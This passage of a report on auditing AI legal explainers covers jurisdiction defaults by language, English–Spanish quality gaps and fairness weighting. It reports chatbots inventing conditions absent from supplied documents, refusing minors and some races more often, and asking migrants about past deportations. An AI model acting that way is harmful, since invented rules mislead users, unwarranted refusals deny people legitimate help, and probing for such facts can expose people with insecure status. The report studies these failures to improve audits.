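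Even when given the right documents, models can add rules that the documents do not contain. Daitx and Amar (2025), in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, tested models on questions about studying abroad. Both work for ApplyBoard, a company that helps students apply to foreign universities. For questions that depend on current policy, such as which passports allow entry without a visa, they gave the models official pages saved on a fixed date. Some models that reasoned step by step used the pages well, but others added plausible conditions or merged the rules of two countries. Smaller models did this more often. An Indian student who is given a mix of Canadian and Australian visa rules may prepare the wrong documents for both countries.

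Some checks can catch errors before a user sees them. A program can look up every cited article in the official text, which Alrajeh expects would expose nearly all of the fabricated citations in the Saudi study. Repeating a question can also reveal uncertainty. In the three-city study, the more consistently a model gave a response across ten attempts, the less likely that response was to contain errors. Repeating questions needs few resources and no legal database, but it would miss an outdated rule that a model gives every time.

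Combining models could also help, at least for established law. Together, the 25 models in Immigration Bench met about 93% of the checklist items, while the best single model met 75.4%. A developer could not easily reach 93%, because someone would have to know which model was right about each item. For the rules from 2025 and 2026, the 25 models together met only about 29%, so switching to a different model would not solve the problem.

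Vals AI attributes the remaining gaps partly to immigration knowledge being scattered across government departments, immigration courts and lawyers' practices. Search cannot find unpublished memos or an office's unwritten habits. For questions that depend on these, it may be best for an explainer to refer the user to a qualified adviser, but models are also weak at making referrals. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports on a separate test of 23 models for people with civil legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services. A developer could compensate by keeping a list of advisers for each area and legal status, starting with the groups whose rules the model gets wrong most often.

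## How the language of the question affects the answer

Some of the groups whose rules models know least well also ask about those rules in a language other than the one the law is written in. A Syrian refugee in Berlin, for example, may ask in Arabic about German housing benefit. If the model answers badly, the cause may be the Arabic question, the German legal text or the model's weak knowledge of that law, and each would need a different remedy.

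### Separating language from law

The language of the question, the language of the legal text and the country whose law applies are easy to confuse because they often go together. For example, a question about Saudi law will often be in Arabic, like the law's official text. The table gives made-up accuracy scores for three chatbots answering questions about Saudi law and about EU law, which has an official English text.

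| | Saudi law, asked in Arabic | Saudi law, asked in English | EU law, asked in Arabic | EU law, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A knows little Saudi law | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Chatbot B is weak in Arabic | 40% | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Chatbot C struggles when the question and the legal text are in different languages | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% |

An auditor who tested Saudi law only in Arabic and EU law only in English would see just the first and last columns of scores. Chatbots A and B would look identical, although A needs better legal material and B needs better Arabic. Chatbot C would seem to have no problem.

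A crossed design avoids this by asking about every law in every language. Write s(law, language) for the average score. The auditor can then calculate three gaps:

language gap = ½ [s(Saudi, English) + s(EU, English)] − ½ [s(Saudi, Arabic) + s(EU, Arabic)]

law gap = ½ [s(EU, Arabic) + s(EU, English)] − ½ [s(Saudi, Arabic) + s(Saudi, English)]

mismatch gap = ½ [s(Saudi, Arabic) + s(EU, English)] − ½ [s(Saudi, English) + s(EU, Arabic)]

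Chatbot A has a law gap of 50 points, B has a language gap of 50 points, and C has a mismatch gap of 20 points. All their other gaps are zero.

A law gap could still come from either the country or the language of its statutes. To tell which, an auditor can compare countries that legislate in the same language. Curran and colleagues chose Los Angeles, London and Sydney partly for this reason, so language cannot explain the differences they found between the three cities. An auditor can also vary the language while keeping the law the same, for example by using Swiss federal statutes, which have equally official texts in German, French and Italian.

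*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) kept the facts of each case the same and changed which law applied. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. Under California law, the 16-year-old may be able to cancel it, and under German law, it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase. Models often chose the right set of three conclusions but failed to match each one to its jurisdiction. A model may therefore apply the wrong jurisdiction's rule even when the question names the right one.

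### The country a model assumes

When a question names no country, a model can ask for one, answer in general terms or assume one. The country it assumes is its jurisdiction default. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* tests whether this default depends on the language of the question. The researchers wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", and removed references to countries, agencies and statutes. They gave each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four from US developers and three from Chinese ones.

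They repeated this with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only a single best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's rules each one described. The table combines the results for the seven models.

| Instruction | Language | US law | Chinese law | Another country or region | Comparison of several | General answer |
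|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| None | Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Be helpful | English | 25% | 1% | 1% | 28% | 45% |
| Be helpful | Chinese | 1% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
| Give one answer | English | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Give one answer | Chinese | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

When told to give one answer, models described US law in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and Chinese law in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. This instruction tripled the share of English responses that assumed US law, but it made little difference in Chinese because 51% of responses assumed Chinese law without it. A developer who removes the instruction would therefore mainly help people who write in English.

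English speakers also got more warning that the rules vary between countries. With no added instruction, 46% of English responses compared several countries, versus 12% of Chinese responses.

The developer's home country does not explain these results. Under the single-answer instruction, the Chinese models defaulted to US law for 81% of English prompts and the American models for 70%. All seven models leaned in the same direction under every instruction, but to different degrees. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 defaulted to US law in 25% of its English responses and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%. A second annotator checked 150 responses and agreed with the first on 83% of them, so coding errors are unlikely to account for gaps this large.

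A plausible cause is that phrases such as "income tax" appear mostly alongside American agencies in English training text, while their Chinese equivalents appear alongside agencies in mainland China. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The English ones use the American spelling "labor". The Chinese ones are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan, and one contains *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a review procedure in mainland law. The prompts also read like headings, whereas someone with a real problem might mention a city, a currency or an employer, which would help the model infer which country's law applies.

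### Why this harms migrants most

Language is a good guide to which country's law applies for people who have stayed where most others speak their language, but a poor one for people who have moved. As with guessing nationality from surnames, the errors affect a minority. A chatbot that assumed Chinese law whenever someone asked in Chinese about unemployment insurance would usually be right, but it would give the wrong rules to everyone who needed the Canadian ones.

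Native English speakers outside the United States face a similar risk. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* cites a 2026 report of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax advice that applied US rules. Someone who grew up in Canada will probably notice a reference to the IRS, the US tax agency, but a person who arrived last month may not know which agency collects taxes in Canada. They may look for the wrong office or never learn about a benefit they could claim. They will also have more trouble checking the answer if they don't read the official website's language well. The audit examined only the models' responses, so it cannot show how often any of this happens.

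### Asking which country's law applies

A chatbot can avoid assuming the wrong country by asking which one the question is about. The location of the user's device would often indicate the country, but a retired woman in Toronto may be asking about a pension she earned in Shanghai.

Questions like this delay the answer, and the audit's researchers warn that frequent ones may burden newcomers who do not yet know the official vocabulary. The size of the burden depends on the question. Almost anyone can say which country they mean, but many newcomers could not say whether a federal or a provincial scheme covers them.

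A rough rule is to ask when:

chance that the assumed country is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking

Suppose an AI system assumes from the language of a question which country's law the user needs. If 10% of users need another country's law, and each loses five hours because of a wrong answer, the average loss is 30 minutes per user. Answering a question about the country takes a few seconds. If only one user in 1,000 needs another country's law, the average loss falls to 18 seconds, so asking saves much less time. But that one user still loses five hours, while the other 999 lose nothing. Fairness to migrants is therefore a reason to ask even when asking saves little time overall.

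It is better for a chatbot to ask which country a question concerns whenever the answer depends on it, whatever language the user writes in, and to remember the reply for the rest of the conversation. If it asked only people who write in minority languages, only they would have the extra work of answering, and a Nigerian who wrote in English could still get an answer based on US law.

The audit also recommends that a chatbot begin by stating its assumption if it answers before it knows the user's country. "These are the rules in mainland China. Do you live somewhere else?" takes almost no time to read and makes a wrong assumption easy to spot. Covering several countries at length would be safer in one respect, but harder to read.

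A model may also ask clarifying questions more readily in one language than in another. Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar (2024), in *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers*, asked ChatGPT in English and French which bank a newcomer to Canada should use, and then told it to choose one. It named a bank immediately in French, but in English it first asked about the user's priorities and recommended the same bank only after further discussion. They had only one conversation in each language, with GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but an auditor could run the same check on current models.

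### Election answers in English and Spanish

Language can affect the quality of an answer even when the model knows which law applies. The best recent evidence is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online disinformation. In June 2026, ISD asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten US states, in both English and Spanish, with web search on and the location set to the relevant state. Analysts compared the 1,800 answers with official information.

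The answers were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English and 55% of the time in Spanish. This difference is a failure of quality parity, because a state's election rules are the same whichever language a voter speaks, so no legal classification could justify it.

Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. Even in Spanish, GPT-5.5 did better than four of the other five models did in English, so a Spanish speaker could gain more by changing chatbots than by switching to English.

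Incomplete answers accounted for about 64% of the decline. De la Fuente and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if its main point was correct but a voter who followed it could still run into trouble, such as missing a deadline or having a ballot rejected. Only 42% of Spanish answers about whether a voter could vote by mail were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Outdated or false answers also rose, from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Literal translation caused some of the confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices.

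The gap almost disappeared when the researchers asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections. The models refuted the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones.

Less frequent searching in Spanish may partly explain the gap. When answers to voters' questions cited no sources, only a third were complete overall, and less than a tenth of the Spanish ones were. One in six Spanish answers about false claims cited no sources, compared with about 3% of English ones. If the same was true for voters' questions, answers without sources could account for about half of the 16-point gap. According to ISD, De la Fuente has also suggested that models have fewer sources to draw on in Spanish.

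The researchers asked each question only once, so small differences between models or states may be due to chance. They also chose states with disputed or recently changed rules, where mistakes are more likely. In October, after these tests, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now includes voting information compiled with election officials, "across languages". This may have narrowed the gap for ChatGPT's users.

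### Law exams and translated questions

The gap appears to be even larger on law exams. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 multiple-choice questions in English and 500 in German. It answered 74% of the English questions correctly and 51% of the German ones.

However, the German and English sets contain different questions, not translations of the same ones. Both come from *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a collection of exam questions from the University of Zurich. Fan and colleagues also found that models did worse on Swiss law than on international law or general legal topics. If the German exams deal more often with Swiss law, as seems likely, part of the 23-point gap comes from the law rather than the language. Testing Saudi law only in Arabic and EU law only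 in English would mix the two effects in the same way.

The gaps between languages were mostly smaller when Ioannou and colleagues used documents with official translations. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, scored 3.77 out of 5 in English, 3.79 in Maltese and 3.32 in Greek when picking out key phrases from judgments of the EU's highest court. This task requires understanding a provided document, which is easier than recalling a rule.

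The wording of an instruction can also change which language gets more accurate answers. When Ioannou and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify contract terms by how fair they were to consumers, its accuracy with a basic instruction was about 44% in English and 52% in Polish. With a more forceful instruction, it was 66% in English and 65% in Polish.

*TW-LegalBench* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it keeps the law fixed. It uses multiple-choice questions about Taiwanese law, translated into English and simplified Chinese. GPT-4o's average accuracy was similar across languages, but its accuracy varied by area of law. The model did better in English on a statute about officials' property declarations, whose terms have precise English equivalents because the statute draws heavily on American ethics laws. Translation also made some questions easier, because the simplified Chinese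 versions sometimes replaced formal terms with everyday ones.

### Less widely spoken languages

Most evidence about less widely spoken languages comes from general tests rather than legal ones. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on 50 questions about facts, reasoning, technical subjects and culture, and an AI model helped grade the answers. The average score was 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian.

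Aya Expanse, a model designed for many languages, produced more than half of each gap. It scored 82% in English, 16% in Kazakh and 5% in Mongolian, and it often wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh. Without it, the gaps shrink to about 6 and 8 points. A group of five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, lost only 4 to 5 points. For Kazakh speakers who use a leading chatbot, the gap may therefore be much smaller than the headline figure, at least on general questions.

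The remaining errors may be hard to notice. Fluency scores fell by 11 points in Kazakh, but almost all of that drop could be due to Aya's answers in the wrong language, which received no marks for fluency. The other models' Kazakh may have read nearly as well as their English, even when the content was wrong.

Beibitkhan also told the models to translate each question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. This raised the scores of two models trained on substantial amounts of Chinese and English by 2 points in Kazakh and 4 in Mongolian. It slightly lowered the scores of the five models trained mainly on English. Developers should therefore test the method on their own model before relying on it.

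The problem used to be far worse. In a 2024 study, Nejadgholi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 in 32 languages which vaccines a newcomer's children should get in Canada. The English answer included 91% of the 11 vaccines on the official list, the Chinese answer 64% and the Arabic answer 45%. Answers in Somali, Tamil, Igbo and Gujarati included none in three attempts, and the Igbo answer discussed children's books and birth control. This was one health question put to an old model, so the result is useful mainly as history.

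### Why the findings disagree

In Alrajeh's study of Saudi and EU data protection law, the language of the question made little difference. It is the only study here that tested both laws in both languages. The table combines the results for both laws.

| Model | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 65% |

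Accuracy across the three models combined is about 62% in each language. The margin of error for the difference between languages is roughly 10 points, so the study could have missed a small gap but probably not one as large as the 16 points between English and Spanish.

The type of answer probably explains much of the disagreement. Alrajeh asked mainly for an article number or a yes or no, and such answers leave no room for omissions. Voters needed deadlines, exceptions and lists of documents, and most of the decline in Spanish came from answers that left these out. The other results largely fit this explanation. Language mattered little for the multiple-choice questions on Taiwanese law and for refuting false claims about elections, but a great deal for the list of vaccines. If this is right, a test that uses only short answers will underestimate how much language affects the people asking.

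The choice of laws may also have hidden a language effect in Alrajeh's study. The models answered so accurately about EU law and so poorly about Saudi law that asking in a different language was unlikely to change the result. A law that models answer questions about with moderate accuracy would be a better test.

Another difference is that Alrajeh's models answered from memory, while the election models could search the web. A system that searches must find the right text as well as understand the question. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026), which tests English questions about Vietnamese statutes, suggests that finding the relevant law may be a bigger obstacle than the stage at which the system translates. The gap can still be small when a system searches. In *A Graph-based RAG for Energy Efficiency Question Answering* (2025), a system that retrieved documents about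 Italian and Swiss energy rules did almost as well in English as in Italian. It was slightly weaker on country-specific points when the question was not in the documents' original language, a small mismatch gap like chatbot C's.

Researchers could test these explanations together by asking about the same laws in several languages, with search on and off. They would need to ask both which article applies and what the person should do. If the gap between languages appeared only in answers to the second question, developers would need to make those answers more complete in each language. If it appeared only with search on, they would need to improve how the system finds the law.

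## Unequal stakes, refusals and levelling down

An incomplete answer about postal voting can make someone lose their vote. A similar gap in an answer about immigration can cost a tourist a visa fee, or lead officials to remove an undocumented person from the country. Quality parity treats these mistakes as equal if the answers lose the same share of points on a checklist.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) compares two uses of facial recognition. When police use it to find wanted people in a crowd, a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest. But when a government uses it to check visa compliance, a missed match can make someone appear to be breaking the rules and may lead to their deportation.

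### Expected harm

An auditor can include the stakes by multiplying the probability of each error by its cost and adding up the results. For a group g:

expected harm of g = Σₖ Pr(error k | A = g) × cost of error k to a person in g

Suppose 1,000 visitors ask a chatbot whether they can extend their stay, and 1,000 people without permission to stay ask whether they can apply for legal status. In each group, 500 people qualify, and the chatbot tells 50 of them that they don't. It also tells 50 of the 500 who don't qualify that they do. The table uses invented points for the harm from each error.

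| | Visitors | People without permission to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Wrongly told they qualify | 5% of the group, 3 points each | 5% of the group, 30 points each |
| Wrongly told they do not qualify | 5% of the group, 1 point each | 5% of the group, 10 points each |
| Expected harm per person | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

The chatbot is equally accurate for both groups and makes each kind of error equally often, so it passes every error-rate test described so far. But the expected harm is ten times higher for people without permission to stay. The chatbot would have to answer them correctly 99% of the time to reduce that harm to the visitors' level.

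The result depends heavily on how much harm a wrong application is assumed to cause. A visitor who wrongly applies loses a fee, counted as 3 points of harm. Someone without permission to stay loses the same fee and also comes to the attention of immigration officials. If removal counts as 270 points and follows one such application in ten, the average harm per wrong application is 3 + 0.1 × 270 = 30 points. If removal follows only one in a hundred, the average falls to 5.7 points, and the group's expected harm is about four times the visitors' instead of ten times.

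### Who should set the costs

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, propose a set of weights for comparing how fair language models are across nine uses. Legal judgment, medicine, hiring and mental health have a weight of 3, education, recommendations and translation a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots a weight of 1. They chose the weights by asking whether people can undo the harm, whether the users are vulnerable, and how quickly the harm occurs. A model's overall score is:

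HALF = 100 × Σ (weight of dataset × fairness score on dataset) / Σ weights

These weights apply to uses rather than people, so the tourist and the undocumented person would count equally if they asked the same chatbot. Mekky and colleagues give general chatbots the lowest weight because users can look elsewhere and know the systems' limits, but they would classify a specialised legal chatbot differently. That reasoning doesn't fit someone who asks a general chatbot about deportation because they have nowhere else to go. HALF's three questions are still a good way to rank individual errors. A missed deadline that ends a person's right to appeal should count for more than a mistake on a form they can send again.

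Mekky and colleagues accept that hospitals, schools and regulators may reasonably choose different weights, and invite users to recalculate the scores. This works well for a hospital choosing a model. But a company that tests its own chatbot has an interest in the result, and could choose the weights after seeing which errors the chatbot makes. It would be better for a regulator or another independent body to publish the weights before the test, after consulting immigration advisers and people who have held the relevant legal statuses. The law already sets out fees, re-entry bans and rights of appeal, so there is less to dispute when choosing the weights.

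People will still disagree about the rest, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with several sets of weights for harm. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical AI, weights three levels of harm equally, then at 1, 2 and 4, then at 1, 3 and 9. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, but on one dataset the steepest weights roughly halved the share of the work that each method could handle with an error rate of at most 20%. The choice of weights may therefore matter less for ranking chatbots than for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

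HALF's published scores also suggest that modest weights change the results little. Mekky and colleagues report that weighting reorders the eight models they tested, but their unweighted totals do not match the averages of the underlying scores. A plain average of those scores is within about 3 points of the weighted result for every model.

### Three aims for a provider

Suppose a provider can afford one of three plans for improving its chatbot. When the chatbot gives a wrong answer, a visitor loses 2 points on average, a foreign student 5, and a person without permission to stay 20. The three groups are the same size.

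| Plan | Visitors' error rate | Students' error rate | Error rate without permission to stay | Average harm per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 15% | 15% | 1.35 points |
| B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 1.10 points |
| C | 10% | 18% | 4% | 0.63 points |

A provider that wants equal quality would choose plan A, although every group gets more wrong answers than under plan B. A provider that wants the best result for the worst-served group would choose B, because no group has an error rate above 14%. A provider that gives priority to the people with the most at stake would choose C.

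The second aim changes if "worst-served" refers to harm instead of quality. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) defines it this way for lending. Its egalitarian measure is the difference between two groups' expected costs, and its Rawlsian measure is the higher of the two. Under plan B, the worst-off group is the people without permission to stay, at 2.4 points each. Under plan C, it is the students, at 0.9. The Rawlsian aim therefore also favours C.

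The Rawlsian aim can still require large losses for a small gain, since any improvement for the worst-off group outweighs any loss to the others that leaves them better off than that group. The Priority View, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), is more flexible: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Under this view, a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a small benefit to worse-off people. The view does not specify how large the benefit must be, so a provider has to use its judgement.

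Having more at stake is different from being worse off. A wealthy executive facing removal has more at stake than a poor citizen asking about a small refund. Parfit discusses a similar choice between treating a painful illness that affects the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. He thinks putting urgent needs first is defensible, but sets that view aside because it is not about helping the worse off.

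The stakes of the question are the more practical guide for a chatbot, because it can often tell from a question that someone may face removal but would have to guess how their life is going as a whole. Under Plan C, however, the students get more wrong answers than under either of the other plans. A minimum standard for every group would limit how much they could lose.

### Closing a gap by giving worse answers

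Levelling down means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Suppose a chatbot's answers score 95% for citizens and 75% for refugees. If the provider replaces its detailed answers to citizens with short, general ones and the score for citizens falls to 75%, the gap disappears, but refugees get no better answers than before.

Parfit's Levelling Down Objection challenges the view that inequality is bad in itself. People who hold this view have to accept that the provider's change is an improvement in one respect, although it harms citizens and helps nobody. In Parfit's more extreme example, they would have to see something good in blinding everyone who can see, even if this did nothing for people who are already blind.

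Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can reply that levelling down is worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this defence because he thinks a moral theory must be right about which facts make an outcome better, as well as about which outcome is better overall.

Someone can avoid the levelling-down objection and still think the original gap was wrong. One way is to hold that inequality is wrong only when someone is responsible for it, and that the reason to remove it is to benefit those who have less. This fits the chatbot well, since the provider chose which rules to cover. The Priority View also avoids the objection because it is about people's absolute position. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

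Mittelstadt and colleagues show that levelling down can happen in machine learning without anyone intending it. They imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developer first adjusts it to label more Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. When further false alarms would be unacceptable, the developer can still narrow the gap by relabelling white patients whose risk is uncertain as low risk. The system then misses more cancers in white patients without helping any Black patients.

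Relabelling uncertain cases is attractive because the system is often wrong about them anyway, so changing them narrows the gap with little loss of overall accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both cases the gap closed partly because the better-off group's results got worse. An auditor who compared only the size of the gap before and after the change would miss this.

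A fall in one group's score is not levelling down if it results from shifting resources to improve another group's score. For example, if the provider moves two lawyers from citizens' benefits to refugee law, citizens' scores might drop from 95% to 92% while refugees' scores rise from 75% to 85%.

Levelling down can also be a temporary form of pressure. During a dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the state's law. A provider could similarly withdraw a chatbot from everyone until it works for refugees. But levelling down can instead be a way to resist equal treatment, as when Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. The US Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such a remedy can deepen the stigma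 of the original exclusion.

They propose replacing equality with a minimum standard for each group:

score of group g ≥ m, for every group g

If m is 85%, making citizens' answers worse doesn't help the provider pass. Valdrighi and colleagues found a similar contrast in their model of lending, where giving more weight to the Rawlsian measure never lowered any group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to the egalitarian measure could lower the better-off group's rate. However, a provider may be unable to reach the minimum for some groups, and the easiest way to avoid giving them bad answers is to refuse their questions.

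### Refusals and referrals

Suppose 1,000 citizens and 1,000 immigrants each ask a chatbot one question. It answers all of the citizens' questions and gets 100 wrong. It refuses the 800 hardest questions from immigrants, answers the other 200, and gets 20 wrong. The error rate among its answers is 10% for both groups, but 900 citizens get a correct answer and only 180 immigrants do. A refusal does little harm to an immigrant who can ask a lawyer instead, but it leaves an immigrant without a lawyer with no answer.

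Refusals and referrals are therefore answers too, and an auditor should report how often each group receives them. They can also have a cost. In the earlier example, half of the people without permission to stay qualify for legal status, and losing that chance costs 10 points. If people who get no answer do nothing, refusing costs the group an average of 5 points per person. With an error rate e, divided evenly between the two kinds of mistake, answering costs:

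(e / 2) × 30 + (e / 2) × 10 = 20e

Answering is therefore better than refusing if the error rate is below 25%. If the chatbot refers people to an adviser instead, and 40% of them reach one who answers correctly, the expected loss from not answering falls from 5 points to 3, and answering is better only if the error rate is below 15%. The value of a referral depends on whether free advisers exist and have time, which a provider can find out.

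Models sometimes refuse one group more than another for no good reason. Haq and Saldías looked at 706 prompts that Google's Gemma 3 12B refused in some versions and answered in others. On these prompts, its refusal rate differed significantly depending on the race the user stated. It refused far less often when only the user's dialect suggested their race.

Age can have a similar effect. Mekky and colleagues gave Llama 3B, a small model from 2024, messages from people under stress. Its score fell by 35 points when the text identified the person as a minor, largely because it refused to respond, but by only 2 points for adults. In a film recommendation test, 99.4% of its more than 2,200 refusals involved minors. A legal chatbot that behaved the same way would turn away an unaccompanied child who wanted to claim asylum.

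### How often chatbots give legal advice

In most US states, people who are not lawyers may give general legal information but may not apply the law to someone's situation. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues), published in November 2026, tested how often chatbots go beyond general information. Its test, UPLBench, is named after the unauthorised practice of law and uses 65 court cases about unlicensed advice on immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law.

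For each case, the researchers wrote a first-person account of the problem and three requests for the kind of help the court had ruled only a lawyer could give. They gave these to 23 models, with and without naming the user's state, and repeated each conversation three times. An AI model then classified all 26,910 responses using a separate checklist for each case.

The classifier found legal advice in 58.4% of the responses. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Immigration had the lowest rate of the five areas, at 52%. Newer models gave advice more often. Claude Fable 5's rate was 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 before it removed a warning about legal advice from the principles it trains its models on. The two models also differ in other ways, so the policy change may not explain the whole gap.

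These figures do not measure whether the advice was right. A correct and useful answer counts as a violation if it tells the user which document to file, and a refusal counts as compliance. The overall rate also mixes current products with small models from 2023, so it does not describe what a typical user sees today. The classifier agreed with the researchers less than they agreed with each other, so small differences between models are unreliable.

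Models recommended a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81.0% of responses, but did so firmly in only 61.5%. For 22 of the 23 models, referrals became less common after the first request, with a median drop of 12.6 percentage points. A user who keeps asking, perhaps because they have nobody else to ask, is therefore less likely to be told to find a lawyer. Newer models also seemed to refer people less often, but that trend could be due to chance.

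### What an immigration attorney found

Four attorneys, one of them an immigration specialist, each reviewed ten of the conversations. In the immigration conversations, chatbots did not find out enough about users' situations and goals. Their explanations of how to obtain legal status were muddled, and some of the steps they suggested could make migrants more visible to officials who want to deport them. The immigration attorney also warned that some lists of forms were incomplete, so officials might reject an application at once or accept it and later deny it.

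One chatbot offered to fill in a form and asked when the user's permission to stay expired, whether they had overstayed, and whether they had ever been arrested or removed from the country. The attorney thought it should not offer this without clear protection for such information. What a client tells a lawyer is confidential, and the law limits who can obtain it, but neither protection covers conversations with a chatbot. The attorney saw this in only one of the ten conversations, but a text search found that six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had asked directly whether the user or a relative had been deported.

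Ten conversations based on two court cases are too few to show how common these problems are. Reading the original case and the researchers' labels along with the chatbots' replies may also have made the attorneys look for faults.

The two complaints seem to conflict, because a chatbot that asks for missing facts will sometimes ask for facts that are dangerous to disclose. A good lawyer would also ask about earlier deportations, since they can change which applications are safe, but what may happen to the answer is different with a chatbot. Telling it that you have overstayed creates a record that you may not control, whereas naming the passport you hold is usually harmless. The risk of answering therefore falls mostly on people with insecure status.

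A chatbot can often tell users which facts could put them at risk instead of asking them to disclose those facts. It could say, "If you have ever been deported or have stayed past your permitted date, talk to an immigration lawyer before you send this form. You don't need to tell me." This works less well when many facts interact, and a referral is then safer than a long list of questions.

### Is a chatbot better than no help?

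Many people who ask a chatbot about the law cannot afford a lawyer. Supporters of wider access to justice argue that rules against unlicensed advice deny these people a service they need and leave them with nothing instead. Some would exempt chatbots that pass a certification process, and others would stop applying the rules to software. They can also question whom the rules protect, since research cited by Escher and colleagues found that lawyers make more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials report few serious injuries to consumers in a given year.

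Demand for help is high. Since ChatGPT appeared, the number of people representing themselves in US federal civil courts has risen more than 50% above earlier averages. Escher and colleagues reply that more filings do not mean more justice, and cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI get worse results. They want the authorities to enforce the existing rules, but accept that AI may suit tasks with a straightforward goal and process, such as clearing a criminal record.

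Neither side has evidence comparing people who used a chatbot with similar people who had no help, which would settle the matter. The attorneys judged chatbots by the standards of legal practice, which is the right test for someone choosing between a chatbot and a lawyer. People who use AI may also get worse results in court because their cases are weaker, if they turn to it after lawyers have declined to represent them.

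A general ban on legal advice would most harm people without lawyers, and unrestricted advice would most harm those who could face deportation because of a mistake. A provider can address the two risks separately by explaining the rules and the user's options, naming a free adviser before the user takes an irreversible step, and declining to fill in immigration forms that require the user to confess to unlawful stay. That refusal still disadvantages someone who cannot find an adviser before a deadline, so the provider should at least explain where to get the official form and what could happen after it is sent.

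## Auditing an AI system that explains the law

A provider that wants to reduce harmful errors must first find out which users receive them. Suppose an English council pays a company to run Waymark, a fictional assistant on the council's website that answers questions about visas and benefits in English and Bengali. The council hires independent auditors to check whether Waymark serves all residents equally well.

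### 1. Map what the law makes relevant

Before examining Waymark's answers, the auditors review the law. For each kind of question, they list the facts that can lawfully change the answer, the legal source, and the date they checked it.

| Question | Facts that can change the answer | Facts that should not | Source, checked on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do I need a visa for a two-week holiday in France?" | Nationality, type of passport, refugee status | Sex, religion | Regulation (EU) 2018/1806 and the March 2026 suspension for some Georgians |
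| "Can I claim universal credit?" | Age, income, savings, household, permission to stay | Sex, religion | Universal Credit Regulations 2013; Immigration and Asylum Act 1999, section 115 |
| "Have I reached state pension age?" | Date of birth | Sex, nationality | Pensions Act 1995, Schedule 4, as amended |
| "How long do I have to challenge a universal credit decision?" | Date of the decision, reasons for any delay | Nationality, sex, religion | Decisions and Appeals Regulations 2013 |

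The auditors also have to confirm that each rule is in force on the day of the test. Brown's *One Day Before Taking Effect, Federal Court Postpones* describes a US rule that would have given international students fixed periods of stay. A court postponed it the day before it was due to take effect. An auditor whose answer key was based on the published rule would have marked correct answers as wrong.

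### 2. Write matched scenarios and dated answers

The auditors draw their scenarios from questions residents have asked Waymark, after removing identifying details. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. If the auditors picked only the hardest questions, the scores would measure how well Waymark answers hard questions rather than the service residents usually get.

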